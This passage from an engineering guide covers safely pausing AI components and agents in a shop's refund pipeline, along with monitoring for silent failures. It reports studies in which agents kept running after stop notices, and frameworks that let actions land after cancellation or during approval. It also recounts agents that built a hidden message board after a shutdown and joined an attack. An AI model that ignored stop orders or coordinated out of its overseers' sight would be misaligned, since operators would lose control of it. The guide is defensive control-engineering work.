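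The second call to the scorer makes the wait necessary. Suppose staff can correct the order details during a review, and the shop then pays only if the score has gone down. The comparison is valid only if the same scorer produced both scores. All 120 waiting requests have used the scorer once and will use it again. Waiting for the queue to empty doesn't work, because a newly flagged request joins it every minute. If the shop holds back unscored requests, it is back to 90 minutes and 1,500 waiting customers.

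Running both side by side works much better. The rule takes over for new requests, and the scorer stays on only for the second look at the 120 old ones. The rule flags 80 requests an hour, which keeps staff fully occupied, so they reach the last of the 120 after 90 minutes, and engineers can then stop the scorer. If the scorer is too faulty to keep until then, the shop can rescore the 120 with the rule and use the rule for both calls. Rescoring is safe because a score changes nothing outside the pipeline and no money has moved.

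Tranquillity is a correct test here only if the same program makes both calls. If the staff's review screen requests the second score itself, that call counts as independent under the rule, and engineers can remove the scorer while 120 requests still need it. The dependency map should therefore record which program makes each call.

### Why agents are harder to stop

An agent decides as it works whether to call a component again, so the cautious assumption is that any task that has used the component may use it again until the task ends. Version consistency then requires waiting for every such task to finish before pausing the component. If an agent gets stuck in an endless loop, as Hou and colleagues found can happen, the wait would never end.

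An agent can also leave behind work that doesn't appear among its tasks in progress. Suppose the shop's decision model were an agent, and engineers stopped it at 5 p.m. with no requests open. It might already have asked a helper agent to check a courier's website and pay the customer if the parcel has arrived, or scheduled another attempt at a failed payment for 6 p.m. It might also have saved a note, which another agent will read tomorrow, that a certain customer never needs to send photos. The bank might still be processing a payment the agent sent a second before the stop.

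### Stop functions that let actions through

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps. Frameworks include functions to cancel an agent, limit its running time, or pause it until a person approves an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote a minimal program for each test, without a language model, and recorded exactly when each action took effect.

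| What the operator does | What the operator would expect | What Khan found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses for approval | No action until the decision | Another action in the same step went ahead in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Resumes after approval | Each action happens once | LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated actions from before the pause |
| Cancels | No action afterwards | An action landed after cancellation in all six, though in some only for certain kinds of tool |
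| Sets a time limit | No action after the deadline | Actions landed late in four of the six |

The approval fault arises because frameworks often run several actions in one step at the same time. When one needs approval, the framework pauses only that action. For example, an agent might ask a manager to approve a $500 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The email goes out before the manager decides, and it can't be recalled if the manager refuses. In 1,000 random workflows that Khan generated in LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did.

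Khan then had four language models plan three tasks that tend to trigger the fault, running each model 300 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the model put the sensitive action in the same step as other calls, and in all 215 the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of those runs and DeepSeek's chat model for none.

The fault is probably rarer in everyday use. On a public set of customer-service tasks, two models tended to look things up in parallel but take actions one at a time. None of the 71 steps with an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o sent both actions at once in all 500 runs of five tasks that called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and announcing it. Refunding a customer and telling them about it also takes two separate actions.

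Framework developers could reply that they never promised a complete stop. Khan accepts that some of this behaviour may be deliberate, and claims only that the functions do less than their names and documentation suggest. One framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which seems a better design than accepting the limit and then exceeding it.

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must release each tool action before it runs. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, and refuses any action that a person has rejected or that it has already released. It also refuses everything from a cancelled run, however late the request arrives. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, it released none of them. The gate added about a millisecond to each action.

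The repair works only if every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool's actions go out unchecked. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that let tools connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on its first use, which someone will notice. The shop's payment tool is a natural place for such a gate, since all the shop's money leaves through it. It could refuse any payment belonging to a request that engineers have cancelled.

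Moving to a sturdier platform solves only part of the problem. The Temporal platform records each finished step so that work can resume after a crash. In Khan's tests, it didn't repeat actions, but an action running alongside an approval request still went ahead.

### "Stopped" may describe only the message on the screen

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a similar fault in its author's own coding agent. In one mode, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command made the agent's software immediately report that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and made its change in all three trials. Another command, with a three-second time limit, also finished its work even though the software reported a timeout. When the software itself crashed, the command stopped too in all three trials.

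The paper sets out what a stop should guarantee:

- No tool starts and no request goes to the model afterwards.
- Every open request for approval closes. Otherwise, someone who clicks "Allow" an hour later may still run the step.
- Helper agents stop, and report who stopped them.
- When the model resumes, it receives only true statements about what ran and what didn't.
- The program runs its closing tasks and exits with the correct status code.

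The author's tests confirmed the guarantees about new work, approvals and helpers. The other two guarantees failed in the Ctrl-C trials because the software gave a false report and exited as if it had succeeded.

### Asking an agent to stop

An operator might hope that telling the agent to stop is enough. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well that works. Agents logged in to a server to check its disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, they received a notice to issue no further commands and report what they had done.

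GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped in none of 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half the runs, the stop notice appeared in the output of a command, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output.

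Ignoring an order to stop that is hidden in command output is partly justified, since attackers plant instructions there and developers want agents to distrust them. But some agents also carried on after reading the order in the conversation, where that reason doesn't apply. Asking agents not to begin worked better. When a login banner barred AI agents from the server, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. These are mostly older models, and current ones may obey more often, but an operator would have to measure that for each model in use.

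Munirathinam also tested a stop that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The program around the agent scanned each tool result for the notice and ended the run when it appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. The design nearly guarantees the perfect result, because the model never gets another turn. However, ending the agent's turns doesn't end commands already running elsewhere, so an operator needs to stop those as well.

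### Why safe repetition isn't recovery

Even a stop that works perfectly can interrupt an action already under way. The shop sends a payment about every four seconds. If the bank takes four seconds to confirm each one, suddenly stopping the payment tool leaves about one payment unconfirmed, and the shop's records don't show whether the customer received the money.

The standard precaution is to make the action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The shop would give each refund a unique number, and the bank would ignore a second payment with the same number. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how well this works by crashing an agent's software at chosen points as it added an alert to a log, updated a support ticket or changed the status of a case. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and used a separate record at the receiving end to check what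 had happened.

Three simpler versions of the software, which didn't use unique numbers, repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version repeated none. Xu then switched off only the part that checks with the receiving system after a crash. The software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action and before the software had recorded it, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. With the check on, it could determine this in all 100.

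The difference between the two protections matters more during a pause. Unique numbers make it safe to retry a payment, but nobody retries during a pause. If a customer phones on the second day to find out whether the money is coming, somebody has to ask the bank. If the bank keeps the numbers for only a day, retrying after a longer pause could pay the customer twice.

The check can show that an action happened, that it didn't, or that its outcome is unknown. Software should keep an unknown outcome marked as unknown until a person resolves it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends recording each action before it starts. After a crash, the agent then gets the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating" for any action without a recorded result.

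On the Windows machine, Xu's full version completed 3 actions a second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. That would still be enough for the shop, which sends one payment every four seconds. When Xu made the full version's record-keeping fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than mark them complete without evidence. Xu built the receiving system as well as the software, and a real bank may be less cooperative about repeated numbers or questions.

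### Stopping only what the fault has reached

Stopping a faulty agent doesn't take back output that other agents have already read. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *AIRLOCK* with a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant stored it in memory and later sent wrong commands to a lamp. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 7 wrong commands had gone out and 13 more were still to come. Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the 13. Blocking every device command prevented all of them, but also stopped a healthy automation agent that had never read the schedule.

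Airlock tries to stop only the work that the bad output has reached. It does so in six steps:

1. **Record what each agent reads.** Every computer runs a supervising program that all messages and actions must pass through. It logs them in order, and the agents never hold passwords for the devices themselves.
2. **Combine the logs.** A central coordinator builds a graph of which output influenced which task.
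3. **Trace forward from the alarm.** The coordinator marks the faulty output, then every task that used it after it went bad, then every task that used those tasks' results.
4. **Choose what to block.** The simple option, full quarantine, pauses every marked task and holds its outputs and actions. The finer option calculates the cheapest set of blocks that separates the marked work from the actions worth protecting. In the smart home, it removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp.
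5. **Close the gate and wait.** For the finer option, Airlock applies the blocks and some temporary extra ones. It then waits until every computer has confirmed them and the coordinator has read each log up to that moment.
6. **Release the extra blocks** that the final calculation shows to be unnecessary.

The calculation in step 4 also accounts for time. A block counts only if it will arrive before the action it is meant to prevent, and Airlock allows 0.45 seconds for it to arrive by default. A command due in 0.3 seconds therefore needs a different block. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay to the controls, a version that ignored deadlines let a wrong action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through.

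One experiment compared Airlock with the built-in controls of LangGraph and A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. Seven agents worked through the same tasks on three sites, with the same faults and alarms.

| Control | Runs with no tainted action after the alarm | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94 percent |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0 percent |
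| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0 percent |
| LangGraph, go back to a saved point | 18 of 18 | 16 percent |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83 percent |
| Airlock, cheapest set of blocks | 42 of 42 | 100 percent |

Stopping everything was safe but lost all the healthy work at risk. Stopping one agent kept nearly all of that work but usually failed to contain the fault. Airlock has two options, quarantine and a finer one. The finer option was clearly better only when the fault spread very fast, where it kept all the healthy work and quarantine kept 54 percent. In other cases the difference was too small to be sure of. Quarantine needed 12 control messages a run, compared with 26.5 for the finer option, so it seems a sensible default.

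Constant logging slows the handovers between agents, which took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A. Total workflow time was still within 8.5 percent of A2A's, because the agents spent most of their time on the work itself. Scale is the more serious limit. With 63 agents on 63 simulated sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind the logs. It correctly did not declare the fault contained, but only 1 of 22 runs avoided wrong actions after the alarm. Zhan and colleagues put the practical limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three computers.

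Airlock also depends on the alarm being correct and the agents not trying to evade it. It doesn't clean an agent's memory either. In the smart-home test with the late alarm, the assistant had already stored the bad schedule, so it gave no correct answers under any of the controls.

The shop could apply the same idea without the software. If it stores the scorer's version and the time with every decision, engineers who find that the scorer went wrong at noon can hold only the payments that relied on a score from after noon. The finance team could find the affected credit limits in the same way.

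### Shutting down in order

The record that Airlock keeps shows who read what. The coordinated shutdown that Lu describes needs a record of who started what. The two overlap, but a helper agent may appear only in Lu's record and an agent that happened to read a shared note only in Airlock's, so a careful operator would keep both. For the shop's hypothetical decision agent, Lu's sequence would go like this:

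1. **Before any stop**, record every task that the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions each one uses. Store the record where the agent can't change it.
2. **Disarm anything that the stop would set off.** If a program pays all pending refunds when it hasn't heard from the agent for ten minutes, engineers have to disable it before they touch the agent.
3. **Start the substitute.**
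4. **Stop the agent and cancel the work in the record**, including the helper that is watching the courier's website.
5. **Remove whatever could restart the work**, such as the 6 p.m. payment attempt and the saved note about photos. If another agent has already acted on the note, its work may need to stop as well.
6. **Revoke the permissions** that the agent and its helpers used.
7. **Have a separate verifier check the result** and list anything it couldn't settle.

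The verifier has a much easier job than the agent had, because it can check whether a process is still running without determining whether a refund was justified. But it confirms only what it checks, and it won't check the courier's website unless someone has included it.

If the record has gaps and engineers can't tell which tasks belong to the agent, they have to stop more than they need to, which disrupts unrelated work. Lu presents the sequence as a design and reports no experiments showing how often it succeeds.

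### Compensating for what nobody can cancel

Shutting down an agent cannot reverse a change it has already made in another organisation's system, as Lu points out. Operators can only compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one. Database designers have long used this approach for lengthy tasks, which they call sagas. They split the task into short steps and write an offsetting action for each. If the task has to stop partway, software runs the offsetting actions for the finished steps, starting with the latest.

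| Step in a refund | Offsetting action | What it can't repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark the order as refunded | Mark it as under review | Reports that have already counted it |
| Send the money | Ask the customer or the bank to return it | A fraudster won't cooperate |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

The order of the steps determines how much damage a stop can do. The shop should do everything it can easily reverse before the payment and send the email afterwards. If a refund stops before the payment, engineers can then easily undo the earlier steps. If it stops after the payment, they should finish it, because sending the missing email is easier than recovering the money. They should never have to leave a refund unresolved for longer than it takes to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

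Offsetting actions can fail or run twice like any others, so each needs a unique number and a check of its outcome. They also need a way to run during the pause. If the paused component is the payment tool, the pipeline can't send or recover money, so staff need their own access to the bank.

Restoring an earlier saved state of the software is no substitute for stopping it cleanly, because it resets the program's record of what happened but doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph's function for returning to a saved point, it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

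### A drill that tests the whole team

The shop can't know that any of this works until it has tried it. The safest place to try it is a copy of the pipeline connected to a simulated bank, which records all payments in the order they arrive. The test should include every agent that works with the paused one, because testing an agent alone can't show whether pausing it leaves its helpers running.

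1. **Plant some awkward work.** Give the agent a helper, a payment scheduled for later, a slow command, an approval request that stays open, a saved instruction and a program that starts when the agent goes silent.
2. **Stop it at every stage.** *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests stopping before a request goes to the model, during the reply, during a tool call, while an approval is open, during a closing task and while the software is waiting to retry.
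3. **Count at the bank.** The agent's own report isn't evidence, since the coding agent in that paper reported a stop that hadn't happened. Compare the order of events by sequence number, because two events can have the same timestamp.
4. **Click "Allow" on the old approval request** after the stop, and resend an old payment. The simulated bank should receive neither.
5. **Check what remains.** Someone who didn't carry out the stop should look for running processes, schedules, helpers and working passwords. They should also list every payment with an unknown outcome, and the shop should time how long it takes to settle them.
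6. **Move the clock forward** past the longest timer, which for the shop means at least a week, because of the retraining job.
7. **Repeat it.** A stop can fail only when two events happen almost together. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* repeats its most delicate stages 30 times, which may be too few. A fault that appears in one stop out of 20 has a 21 percent chance of staying hidden through 30 trials, and a 1 percent chance through 90.
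8. **Start new agents and watch them.**

As a last step after a drill, the shop should give new agents the same tasks and access, leave them running for a few days, and check every place they can write for messages to one another. This step comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. As Zhan and colleagues recount, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but used a shared software store as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack. The stop had removed the agents and their messages, but new agents still had the same access to the store.

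## Watching for silent damage downstream

Once the simple rule has taken over from the fraud scorer, the shop's engineers need to know whether the rest of the pipeline is still making good decisions. Uptime and error monitoring won't help much, because it measures only whether each program is running, how fast it replies and how often it reports an error. If a mistake in the switch gave every request a score of 0, the decision model would still reply on time and without errors while the shop paid 30 extra fraudulent requests an hour.

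*FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in services that run language models, explains that silent failures last because they set off no alert, so nobody looks for a cause. A crash or a timeout, by contrast, sets off an alert within minutes, and engineers usually fix the cause within hours or days.

### How long silent failures last

Paul and Nandy measured the difference using 150 incidents, 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger a page to an on-call engineer. They excluded failures with outside causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's own design had made them worse.

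Two researchers independently recorded where each failure began, how it spread, how someone detected it and how long detection took. They then grouped the failures into types. Their agreement reached 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but only after two rounds of resolving disagreements.

The failure was silent in 51 percent of the incidents. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If the shop's fraud scores were stuck at 0, a 12-minute delay would cost $360 in extra fraud, and a 4.2-day delay would cost about $181,000.

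The true gap is probably wider, because the study could include only incidents that someone had noticed and traced to a cause. The 51 percent is less certain, because the company reports came from a few organisations and the public ones mostly involved two software families, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

In one of the company incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model while the system kept using the old model for users' questions. The two models' embeddings weren't comparable, so the average similarity between a question and its retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. The retriever still returned the usual number of passages, and the generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A monitor on the similarity score would probably have caught this on the first day. In their own tests,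 Paul and Nandy used a check that required an average of at least 0.62.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of these failures, and about 70 percent came to light when a person noticed something odd in the output. Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed, which partly explains the tests' poor record.

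One of these failures began when a malformed character made a request fail. A logging mistake then saved the error messages where a model would read them as notes to summarise. The model invented a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and wrote an analysis of it, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A pause could have the same effect if the stopped component's error message reached the next model as ordinary text.

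### Accuracy, confidence and format can all look healthy

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, simulated 200 calls to a customer-profile service that got worse in four stages. More and more of its replies had the right format but lacked some of the data.

| Stage | Partial replies | Accuracy of the decisions downstream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 percent | 0.87 |
| 2 | 22 percent | 0.86 |
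| 3 | 40 percent | 0.85 |
| 4 | 58 percent | 0.84 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.03 in total, which a team could easily mistake for normal variation. An alarm set to trigger when 20 percent of replies were partial would have gone off in stage 2.

In a separate simulation by Pandey, the first step of a five-step pipeline identified a customer with a confidence of only 0.31. The four later steps took that identification as given and had an average confidence of 0.875, but only 41% of results were correct. A monitor that averaged confidence over the whole pipeline would have shown 0.76, which looks acceptable.

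Pandey generated the data for both simulations, so they illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. The paper also describes a real case in which a profile service began to time out and the system filled the gaps with stored or default values. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but no failures appeared in the logs. Engineers could see the problem only by comparing the service's slow periods with changes in the decisions.

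Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran a real model, GLM-5.2, on 60 cases adapted from complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Each case came in four versions: intact, shortened with some detail lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting information added. The pipeline had a decision step, an audit step that looked for problems in the evidence, and an escalation step that tried to resolve them. Of the 720 calls, 713 left a usable record.

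With intact evidence, 48 percent of the outputs had the required format, compared with 72 percent with damaged evidence, so a dashboard that counted correctly formatted outputs would have shown an improvement. Rahman counted an output as successful if it had the right format and its validity field, which held the model's own judgement, was positive. All 85 correctly formatted outputs from intact evidence succeeded, and none of the 385 from damaged evidence did. The validity field therefore already showed the problem, but a format check doesn't evaluate that field.

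The audit step detected the damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs on damaged evidence, but the escalation step recovered none of its 112. Rahman suggests that a monitoring step may lack the information or the authority to fix what it finds. An alarm during a pause should therefore go to someone who can change the pipeline.

The experiment was a single run of one model, which in effect graded itself. The format results with intact evidence were also so poor that the results with damaged evidence could easily look better. The experiment is good evidence that format and substance can move in opposite directions, but not that they usually do.

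### What to watch, from fastest to slowest

The table shows how soon each signal would reveal that the shop's scores had silently become 0, and how much the shop would have lost to extra fraud by then.

| Signal | What changes | Time to detect it | Extra fraud paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of each score | A request has a score with no source | First request | Under $2 |
| Inputs downstream | Staff receive no flagged requests | 10 minutes | $300 |
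| Outputs downstream | Approvals rise from 90 to 93 percent | 81 minutes | $2,400 |
| Graded sample | Fraud among paid refunds rises from 1.1 to 4.3 percent | 20 hours | $36,000 |
| Final outcomes | The accounts show a loss | A week or more | $302,000 or more |

Each request has a field for the source of its score, which the program supplying the value sets to "scorer", "rule" or "score missing". The field should have no default, so that if a program inserts a zero without explanation, the field stays blank and sets off the alarm. The field is easy to check during a planned pause, because every affected request should show "rule". It can't show whether the rule produces bad decisions, so the shop needs the slower signals too.

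Staff can learn more from changes in the inputs and outputs of downstream components. They normally receive about one flagged request a minute. If flags arrive at random, an alarm set to go off after ten minutes without a flag would give a false alarm about once every two weeks, while one set for five minutes would do so about ten times a day.

Engineers should look at the spread of values as well as the average. If a substitute gave every request the scorer's old average score, the average wouldn't change, but no request would reach the flagging threshold. In another of Pandey's simulations, a recommendation system's outputs narrowed from 20 categories to 3 over five weeks, while its accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88.

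A graded sample is a random set of finished cases that somebody checks in full. The figure in the table assumes that staff use their 20 spare reviews an hour to check paid refunds. They need about 400 checks to be confident of the change. During the pause, the simple rule leaves them no spare reviews. If they moved eight reviews an hour from flagged requests to random paid ones, about two more frauds an hour would get through, at a cost of $120. That loss is hard to justify for a pause of a few hours but reasonable for one of several days.

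Reading a few cases from start to finish takes much less effort. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented claim, but once wrongly reported a text as cut short because it had seen only a sample of it, so a model that grades samples also needs checking.

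Final outcomes, such as confirmed fraud and customers who don't come back, arrive too late to protect the shop during a one-day pause. They are still worth collecting because they show whether the faster signals measured the right thing.

### How many requests it takes to see a change

The 81 minutes in the table come from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give in a guide for researchers in medical education:

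n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of requests needed in each of two periods, one normal and one suspect, and p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates in those periods. For an accepted false alarm risk of 5 percent, z₁ is 1.960, and for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, z₂ is 0.842.

With the score at 0, the 30 frauds an hour that staff would have refused are approved, so approvals rise from 900 to 930 an hour. The calculation is then

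n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,353

At 1,000 requests an hour, the shop needs 81 minutes of suspect data, or about 1,350 requests, to detect the problem. By then it has lost about $2,400 to some 40 extra frauds. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, uses a slightly different formula that gives 1,356 requests. A "score missing" marker shows the problem at the first request, at most 3.6 seconds into the pause.

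Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. With the simple rule working as planned, staff catch 20 frauds an hour instead of 30, and approvals rise to 91 percent. The shop would need about 13,500 requests, or 13 and a half hours, to detect that rise. The approval rate can therefore show that a substitute has failed completely, but not that it is a little worse than expected.

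Naqvi and colleagues explain that the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power treat a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. That ratio suits research better than fraud, where a missed problem costs the shop $1,800 an hour. But frequent false alarms are a problem too. If the shop repeated the 5 percent test on every new batch of 1,353 requests, it would run about 18 tests a day and get nearly one false alarm daily. At 1 percent, it would get one about every eight days, but each test would need about 2,000 requests. The shop would then take two hours to detect the fault and lose $3,600 to extra fraud.

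Engineers under pressure will also be tempted to repeat the test before the batch is complete. Testing the same growing data ten times raises the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 percent. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this with tests designed to be run only once. Netflix switched to sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each look and so keep the overall risk of a false alarm fixed no matter how often people check.

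Their tests have two stopping rules. They raise an alarm as soon as the new version is clearly different from the old one, and they accept the new version once any remaining difference is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance the developers chose beforehand. In one case, the method needed only 11 seconds of data to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, and in another it needed 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The older tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. The shop could use the same rules, but it would wait longer because it has much less traffic than Netflix.

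### Pausing a small share of the traffic first

If the pause isn't urgent, the shop can move a small share of its requests to the rule and increase the share in steps. Engineers release new software this way and call the small group a canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing new software, recommends comparing the small group of traffic on the new version with the rest of the traffic at the same time. Comparing traffic before and after the change is riskier because customers behave differently on Mondays and Sundays. Engineers also have to measure the two groups separately. If 5 percent of traffic goes to a version that fails 20 percent of the time, the overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which is easy to miss.

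The shop can adapt the formula by dividing the p₁(1 − p₁) term by the ratio of the comparison group's size to the paused group's size. If the paused group's scores were wrongly fixed at 0, the error would show up in the approval rate as follows.

| Share of requests paused | Requests needed in the paused group | Time | Extra fraud paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 609 | 12 hours | $1,100 |
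| 20 percent | 764 | 3.8 hours | $1,400 |
| 50 percent | 1,353 | 2.7 hours | $2,400 |
| All, compared with an earlier period | 1,353 | 81 minutes | $2,400 |

Pausing the component for only 5 percent of requests reduces the loss by only about half, because the test needs several hundred requests however slowly they arrive. The saving is much larger when engineers can find the fault from a faster signal. If they see a missing source field and take an hour to respond, the shop loses $90 with the component paused for 5 percent of requests and $1,800 with it paused for all of them.

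Some problems also don't show up when only a small share is paused. With 5 percent paused, staff would receive 61 flagged requests an hour instead of 60, and they would receive the 80 they have time to review only at 100 percent. Google adds that slowdowns usually appear only under heavy load, so the last step should include a busy period even if the pause began at a quiet hour. Each step should also last longer than the slowest task, which in the shop is a staff review.

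The two groups can affect each other. A fraudster who fails in one could try again and land in the other, so the shop should assign groups by customer rather than by request. The groups also share one staff queue, so if the rule flags too many requests, it would delay both.

A decline in quality can go unnoticed even during a gradual release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. The company's benchmarks and small test groups didn't catch it, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A routine change on August 29 made the error more common, and in the worst hour two days later it affected 16 percent of requests. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company now plans to run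 quality tests continuously on its live systems.

The other episode, in the spring of 2026, involved three separate changes to Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic withdrew it after a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop, and has since promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

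The shop should avoid other changes to the pipeline during a pause so that engineers can tell whether the pause caused a change in the signals. Google advises running only one canary at a time for the same reason.

### Setting limits before the pause

Engineers should decide beforehand what would end the pause, what would extend it to more traffic, and what would make them stop more of the pipeline. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that a small-scale trial must have an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. Without these, people have to negotiate a limit while losses grow.

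To set the limits, the shop needs to know what the substitute does when it works. It can find out by running the rule alongside the healthy scorer for a week, without acting on the rule's results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such "shadow" runs for high-risk uses, followed by limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance. For a full pause of the scorer, the limits might look like this:

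| Signal | Expected | Limit | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of each score | "Rule" on every request | One request with no source | Hold its payment and call an engineer |
| Flags sent to staff | 80 an hour | None for 10 minutes | End the pause, or hold new payments if the scorer is unsafe |
| Staff queue | 120 waiting | 160 waiting | Flag only the largest refunds |
| Fraud found by staff | 20 cases an hour | Fewer than 10 in an hour | Ask the manager whether to hold large refunds |

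The last limit would produce a false alarm about once every 200 hours if frauds arrive at random. It may also go off for a harmless reason, such as a temporary drop in fraud attempts, so a person needs to judge each alarm. A missing source has no harmless explanation, so software can respond to it without human review.

A staged pause needs a rule for when to widen it. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), a new feature goes to more users as long as a sequential test finds no significant difference. That is risky when data are scarce, because a test on 50 requests will rarely detect a difference. The acceptance rule from Lindon and colleagues is safer because it requires enough data to rule out a difference larger than the tolerance. The shop could widen the pause from 5 to 20 percent only when the data rule out a rise in approvals of 3 points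 or more.

The right limits also depend on conditions that change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the period engineers use for comparison may itself be shifting, and treats both the period's length and the margin for reversing a change as things to test. Before the pause, the shop could replay last month's records through its alarms, count how often they would have gone off, and adjust the limits.

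Engineers should also record when each stage began and ended, which requests it affected and which alarms went off, so staff can later review the payments made during that time.

### Keeping the alarms credible

Google warns that operators ignore or disable checks that go off too often, and recommends using at most about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reflect harm to users. The shop could start with the four signals in its table and add others only when it finds a failure that those four would miss.

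A source field and a count of flags add almost no overhead, while quality checks between components add a fraction of a second to each request. Staff review is the most expensive check, so the shop should reserve it for cases the automatic signals leave unclear.

Alarms can also fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and reported success each time. Wu found this by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. The shop can test its alarms in the same way before the pause, by sending a test request with no source field and seeing whether an engineer gets a call.

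Wu's system also had a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting blocked one, another only wrote a line in a log, and a restart program reported success without checking. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the thing it watches. If the shop's fraud scorer runs on the same server as the program that sends alerts, shutting down that server would stop the alerts too.

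## Bringing the component back after other models have adjusted

Engineers can restart the fraud scorer quickly once they have repaired it, but the pipeline around it will have changed in the meantime. Other models may have been retrained, agents may have saved notes, and staff will have found workarounds. The scorer can therefore cause new errors even if it works exactly as it did before.

### What changes while a component is away

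A model that retrains on recent data also learns from data recorded during the pause. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues note in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023) that teams frequently retrain live models on the latest data. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes an example based on a real outage at Google. A program that fetched data began to fail on some requests and returned its error code, −1, instead of the value. Since −1 was a valid number for that input, everything looked normal. The live data, including the error codes, later became training data.

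The shop's retraining job avoids this fault by skipping requests marked as having no score. Adding the staff verdicts from the pause could skew the training data, because the simple rule sends staff only large refunds to new accounts. Those verdicts would include hardly any small frauds or frauds by long-standing customers, so a scorer trained on them might learn that both are rare.

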